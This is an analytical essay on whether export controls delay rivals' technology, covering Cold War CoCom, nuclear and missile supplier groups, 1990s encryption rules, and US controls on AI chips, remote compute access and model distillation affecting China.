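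These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the lead in the 1970s can hardly have been both two to five years and ten to twelve unless microelectronics was a very unusual part of electronics. Mountain was estimating the effect of his own programme, and the later figures came from a department that wanted stricter controls. All the estimates measure the lead, which is not enough to work out how much delay the controls caused.

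If the lead shrank by six years in about ten, as the Farewell figures suggest, Soviet microelectronics covered about sixteen years of American progress in that time. This is hard to reconcile with Lind and Mastanduno's main explanation of the Soviet lag, that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it needed but failed to absorb it. Installing an unfamiliar process could make Soviet managers miss their quotas. Engineers copied Western chips, but by the time they had reproduced a plant, the West had moved on to newer technology. The chemical industry bought Western equipment legally but remained dependent on its suppliers. Managers at one plant made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

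The chemical case is good evidence for the absorption argument because the Soviets had both the equipment and the exporters' help and still did badly. It is weaker evidence about weapons. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that the Soviet military, which had first claim on money and talented engineers, was reasonably good at innovation. For the military sector, the evidence seems to support little more than Philip Hanson's judgement, in his 1981 study of Soviet-Western trade, that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay their development. Denial and poor absorption also compound each other, since a stolen machine arrives without training, spare parts or technical support.

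Lind and Mastanduno say that if CoCom's goal was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military rival, it clearly failed. It might still have succeeded by Schelling's test, if delaying Soviet electronics by a few years was worth more than the lost trade and the disputes between allies. Nobody has good enough data to settle whether it was.

### Wassenaar and the supplier groups

CoCom closed in 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc, its main target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. By 2025 it had 42 members, including Russia, India and South Africa. Members maintain a common control list and exchange information about exports, but each decides whether to approve its own sales. The arrangement names no target countries, although most members originally had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind.

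Wassenaar is much weaker than CoCom because a member can list an item and then sell it to whomever it likes. CoCom could at least organise against a common enemy, but Wassenaar's members include Russia, one of the likeliest targets of Western controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the list, continued to sell sensitive items to unstable destinations and used the information exchange to gather intelligence. China has never joined Wassenaar.

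Three older groups coordinate controls on exports relevant to weapons of mass destruction. They are also informal arrangements among suppliers, and their members carry out the agreed rules through national law.

| Group | Began | What it covers | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, nuclear materials | India's nuclear test of 1974 |
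| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, germs and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Fear that more states would get missiles able to carry nuclear warheads |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods | The end of CoCom |

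In 2004 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 also obliged every member state to control goods that could help terrorists and other non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most countries belong to none of the multilateral export control groups, so the resolution closed a gap in the formal rules, though not necessarily in their enforcement.

The groups find it hard to add a technology before anyone knows what its military uses will be. Jones describes failed attempts to put 3D-printing equipment on the missile group's list in 2014 and on the nuclear group's list in 2016. Wassenaar agreed to control one specialised type of 3D printer for gas-turbine blades, mainly so that buyers couldn't substitute it for equipment already on the list. Its members also listed some intrusion software in 2013, then narrowed the rule after American companies objected.

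There is little direct evidence of how much delay the Australia Group's controls on chemical and biological goods have caused. Gallagher and colleagues judge that cooperative arrangements for chemical, biological, space and missile technology have evolved slowly but provide security benefits that outweigh their fairly low costs. Those arrangements consist of agreed rules and compliance checks, which supplier controls like the Australia Group's supplement, so only part of the benefit can be credited to the group.

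Export controls on missiles had mixed results. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Pollack (2011) found that diplomacy over export controls had reduced the supply of missiles, and that this diplomacy and pressure on importers were the two most effective policies. Yet Iran, Syria and North Korea were deploying more missiles and moving from liquid to solid fuel. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) describes a perception that the missile control regime is a tool the haves use against the have-nots. It adds that a later code of conduct had looser requirements to attract more members, but met the same suspicion.

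### Do supply controls slow nuclear programmes?

Researchers have studied the nuclear case most closely. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that the hardest step in building a bomb is making the fissile material. A state can produce plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing, or it can enrich uranium. Enrichment is usually done with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin at about the speed of sound to separate the useful isotope from the rest. A supplier group that wants to prevent bombs therefore cares most about enrichment and reprocessing plants.

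Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that states that receive sensitive nuclear help are more likely to build a weapon, after allowing for other influences such as industrial development. Such help provides proven designs and advisers who have learned from earlier mistakes. It can also lower costs and shorten the period in which other countries can interfere. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists, and by 1967 Israel had a bomb. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive help, but both refused, and it never got a bomb.

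The contrast between Israel and Egypt is striking, but the two countries also differed in many other ways. Kroenig had earlier found that states tend to give sensitive assistance to countries that share an enemy with them. The recipients may therefore have wanted the bomb more than other states did, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Six of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 did so without sensitive assistance as he defines it.

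It is less clear whether ordinary civilian help has the same effect. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) argues that peaceful nuclear cooperation causes insecurity, while *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) defends the view in its title. The disagreement matters for policy because banning reactor exports would end most civilian nuclear trade, which a ban limited to enrichment plants would not affect.

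Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that when many countries sell nuclear technology, buyers can obtain lower prices and looser safeguards because each seller fears losing the contract to a less scrupulous rival. Buyers lose that advantage when the sellers form a cartel. From 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union worked together through the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and to tighten the conditions on reactor sales. Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and found that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. Seven of the ten states that ever acquired nuclear weapons did so by 1974, two did between 1975 and 1990, and one has done so since.

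The timing fits her theory, but there are only ten cases, and the states keenest on the bomb may have built it first. Other things also changed around 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force in 1970, and the United States began to threaten proliferators with sanctions. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that these threats worked better than they appear to have. States with the most to lose from sanctions never start a programme, so governments mostly impose sanctions on the states least likely to give in.

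The strongest evidence against supply controls comes from the history of the centrifuge. Documents at the National Security Archive show that in 1960 American officials already worried that countries could secretly use centrifuges to make bomb material, and that they tried to put Western European research under secrecy and export controls. The technology still spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Between 1987 and 2002 Pakistan, through its scientist A. Q. Khan, passed sensitive nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. None of these three countries needed anything from a member of the suppliers' cartel to get started.

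Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls can restrict. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), he said he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that the technical barrier had faded in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by his count, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few people and little equipment.

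Kemp therefore has the barrier disappearing in the same years that, according to Gheorghe, the cartel was holding down the number of nuclear states. Both could be right, because Gheorghe counts states that built bombs, while Kemp counts states that could enrich uranium. Kemp says that most countries with this ability have not used it to build weapons. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. He thinks such countries valued their economic and security ties more than a bomb, and that norms against nuclear weapons also played a part. If so, the cartel deserves less credit for the small number of nuclear powers than its timing suggests.

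Iraq is a good test because the two accounts explain it differently. Between 1981 and 1991 it tried centrifuges, lasers and chemical methods of enrichment, spent billions of dollars, and failed with all of them. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* presents Iraq as a latecomer that faced a united front of suppliers. Kemp thinks Iraq's own institutions may have been to blame, and he is more confident of this explanation for Libya, which failed despite Khan's help. But he also concedes that technology barriers make such weaknesses worse. A badly run programme that has to make its own parts will probably take longer than one that can buy them.

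### When controls bought time

Controls caused the most delay when the suppliers agreed among themselves, and a common enemy was neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but as Gallagher and colleagues note, they cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to their own allies. CoCom's members were allies, yet they undercut one another to win contracts. Suppliers outside an agreement could also undermine controls. In the 1980s China, which was not yet in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working.

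Countries found it easier to maintain agreement on export controls when the controls covered few items and those items were hard to make. Enrichment plants are rarely bought and have few legitimate buyers, so refusing to sell them provokes little opposition. Personal computers had millions of buyers, and every blocked sale gave some firm a reason to object.

The effect of controls also depended on how fast the technology was advancing. Kemp observes that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has not changed while states' industrial abilities have grown, so controls on it weaken every year. Microelectronics kept advancing, and a Soviet copy of an American chip was out of date by the time a factory could produce it. Controls could therefore help preserve a lead in chips, but they can only delay the eventual spread of a technology that is not advancing.

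Export controls also worked best against countries that would have struggled anyway, such as Libya and, outside its military industries, the Soviet Union. This suggests that they are better suited to slowing a badly run dictatorship than a country with good engineers, competitive firms and a large home market.

Finally, the delay that export controls caused was useful only if other governments acted during it. A state that has to develop everything itself gives them more years in which to notice, and then to offer it protection or threaten it with sanctions. Israel had French help, and by the time American intelligence understood how far it had got, few options remained for persuading it not to build a bomb.

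## Have controls on AI chips slowed China?

Advanced AI chips have few makers, as uranium enrichment plants do, but they also have an enormous civilian market, as personal computers did in the 1980s. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best of these chips out of China. It has changed its rules several times on which chips to withhold and whether Chinese companies may rent chips they can't buy, so there is no single policy to judge.

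### Why advanced chips are a choke point

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC uses machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all of this memory. A buyer cut off at any of these steps can't easily switch to another supplier.

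Foreign chip factories depend on American tools and software, so the United States can use the foreign direct product rule to control what they sell. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have to work with older equipment.

Controls on AI chips can also have some effect even if many chips get past them, because a company training a leading model needs tens of thousands and will want better ones in a couple of years. By comparison, nine machine tools were enough for a Soviet shipyard.

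### Four years of rules

| Date | What the United States did | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the fastest AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Added chips that Nvidia had modified to comply, and purchases for Chinese companies in other countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, then announced in May that it would not enforce it | Little changed |
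| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and required licences for five more countries | Tighter |

The first rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data link and sold China two new chips, the A800 and H800, that calculated about as fast as before. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by restricting chips based mainly on calculating power.

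Nvidia then designed the H20. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 on common AI number formats. But the H20 had plenty of fast memory, which is very important for running a trained model. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban of April 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) targeted a point further up the supply chain by restricting memory as a separate product. This makes it harder for a Chinese firm to build a good AI chip even if it can make the processor.

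The AI Diffusion Rule was much broader. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it required licences for advanced chips worldwide, treated 18 favoured countries more generously, and limited how many chips many others could have. It also put the weights of advanced models on the control list for the first time. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it had no replacement ready.

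In December 2025 President Trump cleared the H200 for export to China, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to American customers, and require the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an outside laboratory in the United States must also test the product before export.

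Few chips seem to have reached China under the relaxed controls. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports figures that a House committee released in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the government approved about 879,000. In July a Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the committee's records list several of the largest orders as "not shipped". Estimates of how much a relaxation helped China should therefore count deliveries, because approvals greatly overstate the effect.

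### How many chips were smuggled?

Chinese companies have also obtained chips without approval. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all AI compute in China, and about as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

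Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The diversion estimate counts chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains outside China. The cases described in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of that.

The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment states specifically that $510 million worth arrived. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that all of the missing chips are in China.

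Epoch AI discounts these allegations because some may be false, then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, a share drawn from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range around that share is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The resulting diversion estimate is 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

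The resale estimate is based on sales by dealers in China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and dealers advertise. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells a year, which it puts at between about 200 and 12,000, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

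The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, because a wrong guess about detection rates wouldn't affect the number of dealers. But both depend on a small number of investigations, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI also averaged random draws from the two estimates, which makes the final interval narrower than either estimate's. Similar figures from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk provide little independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's estimate and Epoch AI borrowed the Center's method for counting dealers.

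The low end of the range is the best supported, since it is close to what investigators have already alleged. It is also fairly clear that smuggling increased. Epoch AI estimates it at about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase followed the H20 ban, which left Chinese buyers with fewer legal options.

### What smuggling costs the control

Under the delay formula, removing a third of China's compute adds ln 1.5 / ln 3 years of delay, or a little over four months, if *g* = 3 and China's compute does not grow (*s* = 1). Smuggling had shortened the delay from the controls by roughly that much by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's lower bound implies two and a half months and its upper bound about nine. If *g* is 6, the central figure falls to less than three months.

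These are national averages, and the leading developers may rely on smuggled chips more than other firms do. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow those chips into China, but even if DePue is right, some of the companies may have rented them abroad.

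Controls still have some effect when chips are smuggled, because smugglers charge for the risk. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A company that bought all its chips this way would get half to two-thirds as much compute for its money, which would set it back four to eight months at *g* = 3. It would also have trouble getting repairs and support.

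The H200 approvals would have mattered about as much as the smuggling. They covered 879,000 chips. Counting each as one H100-equivalent, that compares with a Chinese total of perhaps 1.9 million at the end of 2025. If the approved chips had all arrived at once, they would have shortened the delay by about four months at *g* = 3.

### Megaspeed and the speed of enforcement

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly enforcement can move even when officials know whom to investigate. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company's sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over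 the criminal investigation.

Seventeen months after those inspections, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. The Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict it. Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce. By then, Singapore and Malaysia were running their own investigations.

The delay may not have let more chips through, since Nvidia had already cut Megaspeed off. But one supplier's decision doesn't bind the others, whereas an Entity List entry would. The case also suggests that officials who administer a control may hesitate to use it when the target's government has leverage. Soviet trade was too small to give Moscow much of this leverage over Washington.

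### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips, but it appeared that they could rent them abroad and use them over the internet instead of smuggling them in. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as the controls on China tightened. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because that was a service.

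The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh cites these figures from Nikkei Asia. They are projections, and nobody outside the data centres has a good count of who is using which chips. If a quarter is right, cutting off all remote access would set China back about three months at *g* = 3. If smuggled chips also still made up a third of those inside China, ending both would halve China's compute and set it back seven or eight months in total.

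The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

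According to its text, the rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published on 19 November. ETV Bharat instead reported that it took effect on 16 November, when the Bureau filed it. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

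A significant volume means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among data centres that function as one. They also need a licence if they start with permitted customers and later switch to Chinese ones.

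Checking compliance will be hard because the exporter of a chip now has to learn who will use it remotely and who owns those users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use. This gives exporters a strong reason to ask questions, but it doesn't help them tell whether a newly registered customer is a front. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, and an inspector may struggle to confirm from outside that a cluster does nothing else.

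The Bureau's legal position is uncertain too. It claims that the October 2023 rule already covered data centres abroad whose compute went mostly to a Chinese company, and it has invited companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had earlier supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill to regulate such access. These law firms advise the companies that the rule affects, but the Bureau's own earlier guidance supports their view.

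### What Congress may add

Three bills would make the controls harder for a president to relax. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act as a measure against smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared all three for the annual defence bill in early December 2026. They were not yet law. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip bill from that year's defence bill.

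The Match Act carries the largest diplomatic risk. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. An American law restricting whom Dutch and Japanese companies can supply could cause a quarrel like the one between CoCom members over the Soviet pipeline. But American limits on equipment achieve much less if a Chinese factory can buy a Dutch or Japanese substitute.

### Can Huawei fill the gap?

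The controls will keep working only if Chinese manufacturers cannot replace the chips being blocked. Huawei makes China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei is nowhere near replacing the blocked chips. Defenders of the controls usually cite an estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in total computing power.

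That comparison makes China's shortage look worse than it is, because Nvidia supplies most of the world and Huawei needs to supply only China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had eight or nine per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Still, Huawei's output is very small for an economy of China's size.

Some of Huawei's progress also came from evading the controls. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports a December 2025 letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued against the H200 sales. He wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip, which would depend on Chinese factories, to be a step backwards. If he is right, some of the Huawei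 chips that people cite as proof that controls have failed were made in Taiwan.

Software also makes it hard for Chinese companies to leave Nvidia. Large firms have built their training systems around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another chip means rewriting and testing a lot of code. The Soviet Union had a similar difficulty absorbing foreign technology, though here the unfamiliar technology is Chinese.

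### Have Chinese models fallen behind?

The most direct test is whether Chinese models are worse than American ones. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months from 2023 to the beginning of 2026, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that on a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the leading American model's advantage shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

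Votes on ordinary questions are a poor guide to the gap in capability, because two models can both give a good recipe while only one can find a flaw in an operating system. The seven-month figure is better evidence, but it measures the American lead, not how much the controls delayed China. American companies would probably have had some lead without any controls, since they started earlier and had more money. Chinese developers can also learn from published models and train on the outputs of American ones, so the gap grows less than the difference in compute might suggest.

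There is also little evidence from before the controls to compare with. The first controls came out in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies could still legally buy H800 chips for another year, and DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, which startled American investors in early 2025, on 2,048 of them. Because a badly drafted rule had left those chips legal, V3 is weak evidence of what good engineers can do under tight controls.

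The export applications give a rough idea of how much compute the controls have withheld. If Chinese companies had received all 3.4 million chips that suppliers asked to send them in those six months, China's stock would have risen from about 1.9 million H100-equivalents to 5.3 million. The controls would then have reduced the stock by a factor *k* of 2.8, which implies a delay of about eleven months at *g* = 3 and seven at *g* = 6. This could be too high, because suppliers may have asked for more than they expected to get, and some customers, such as ByteDance, appear in the applications of both Nvidia and its competitor AMD. It could also be too low, because without controls Chinese firms would have bought better chips than the H200 and started years earlier. The calculation can't establish the true delay, but it suggests that several months to about a year is plausible.

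### Who has paid for the controls?

Economists know more about the costs to American firms. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happened to American suppliers when the US government put export controls on their Chinese customers. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value in total, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business by moving supply chains home or to friendly countries.

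The study covers export controls in general, so it doesn't isolate the cost of chip rules. Nvidia is also an unusual case because the AI boom has created several would-be buyers for every advanced chip. It can sell the chips barred from China to other customers, so it loses little money. It would lose more if demand elsewhere weakened. Even with the restrictions, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and nearby markets in the three months to October 2026.

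The clearest costs to Chinese firms are the premium they pay for smuggled chips and the expense of renting chips abroad or adapting to Huawei's. But some Chinese firms gain, since a ban on Nvidia's products gives Huawei customers it might not have won otherwise.

### What can the evidence decide?

Defenders of the controls, such as McGuire, say that compute is the one important ingredient of AI that China can't make in quantity, so selling it chips gives away the main American advantage. Critics, including writers at Brookings and Chatham House, doubt that the controls' benefits are large or lasting. In *DeepSeek Shows the Limits of US Export Controls on AI Chips* (Brookings, 2025), John Villasenor argued that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for decades and had an obvious financial interest, often said that selling more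 chips in China would benefit the United States.

The controls have left Chinese companies with less compute than they want, or they wouldn't pay double for smuggled servers or seek millions of H200s. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the controls haven't kept Chinese developers from building models within a year of the American frontier.

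Villasenor's argument that scarcity drove efficiency is harder to test. American developers have also found ways to use much less compute without facing a ban, so scarcity can't be the only cause. It might have made Chinese engineers somewhat quicker to find such savings, but nobody can observe how quickly they would have found them with plenty of chips.

When the United States allowed H20 exports again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted the imports itself. This weakens the claim that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, because a country that turns down chips it badly needs is probably set on building its own industry whatever the United States does. Controls may still speed that up by giving Huawei guaranteed customers, while limits on equipment and memory slow it down. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

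DeepSeek's next major model, V5, will be a better test of the controls. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If V5 arrives on time and keeps pace with American models, the controls will have lost much of their power to slow the best-run Chinese companies. A late or disappointing V5 would suggest that the controls still slow these companies somewhat, although DeepSeek could also fail for unrelated reasons.

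## Can software, models and know-how be held back?

One leak is enough to spread a file, because whoever gets it can copy it for everyone else, whereas a chip smuggler has to get every crate past customs. The file's owner may not notice the theft, since the original is still there. Governments have still tried to control software, with poor results.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a State Department licence to export it. Officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in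 eight days, and in 1997 a Berkeley graduate student broke another in three and a half hours.

The controls mainly burdened American software companies, and they didn't stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Netscape had to make a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else, while foreign competitors could offer the longer keys. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Because the rules exempted printed books, his supporters also published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

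The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protected source code as speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting companies export most retail encryption, of any key length, after a one-time review.

Anyone determined to have strong encryption in the 1990s could get it, but ordinary people used whatever came with their software, so export controls probably did delay strong encryption for them. Many browsers and servers still supported the short "export-grade" keys after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick that software into using these weak keys.

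### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 2013 the Wassenaar members added an entry on intrusion software to their control list, aimed at companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. It required licences for the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and for the technology used to develop it, but not for the software itself. But security researchers exchange much the same information when they report flaws. Under the draft American rule of 2015, a company might have needed a licence to tell its own engineer in another country about a bug. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

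The United States withdrew the draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted work to report software flaws and respond to cyberattacks. The remaining control has had some use. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence. Companies are much easier to find than copied files because they have invoices and support contracts. But the control depends on how strictly each government licenses exports. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

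### How AI capability leaves a company

A capable AI model can escape its developer's control in several ways, and each calls for a different measure.

| Route | Main measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Tighter security | One success is enough |
| Open release | Withholding or delaying the weights | Another developer may publish an equivalent |
| Distillation | Terms of use, customer checks, detection | It can look like ordinary use |
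| Publication of methods | Secrecy or review before publication | Others may make the same discovery |
| Staff movement | Secrecy agreements, pay, visa rules | People remember what they know |

Model weights are easier to protect than ideas because the files are so large. If a developer lets only a gigabyte of unexplained data leave its servers each day, a thief needs nearly three years to send out a terabyte. An insider with physical access could be much faster, so developers also limit how many people can reach the weights. Some chips can keep data encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor. Security is the least controversial measure because it takes nothing away from customers, but it does not stop capabilities from spreading by routes other than theft.

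Distillation trains a model on a rival model's answers to a great many questions, so it doesn't require a break-in. In its joint inquiry with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distill rival models. A developer can forbid distillation in its terms of use, verify its customers, look for suspicious patterns of requests, and hide the reasoning a model produces before its answer. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts on its Claude models in October 2026. Anthropic then stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that can help extract the model's reasoning.

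Nobody has shown publicly how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The committee attributes "much" of it to distillation, but it consulted American developers, who would benefit from restrictions on their rivals. Distillation may also copy dangerous skills poorly. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained on models that refuse to write exploits, it would have had few exploits to learn from.

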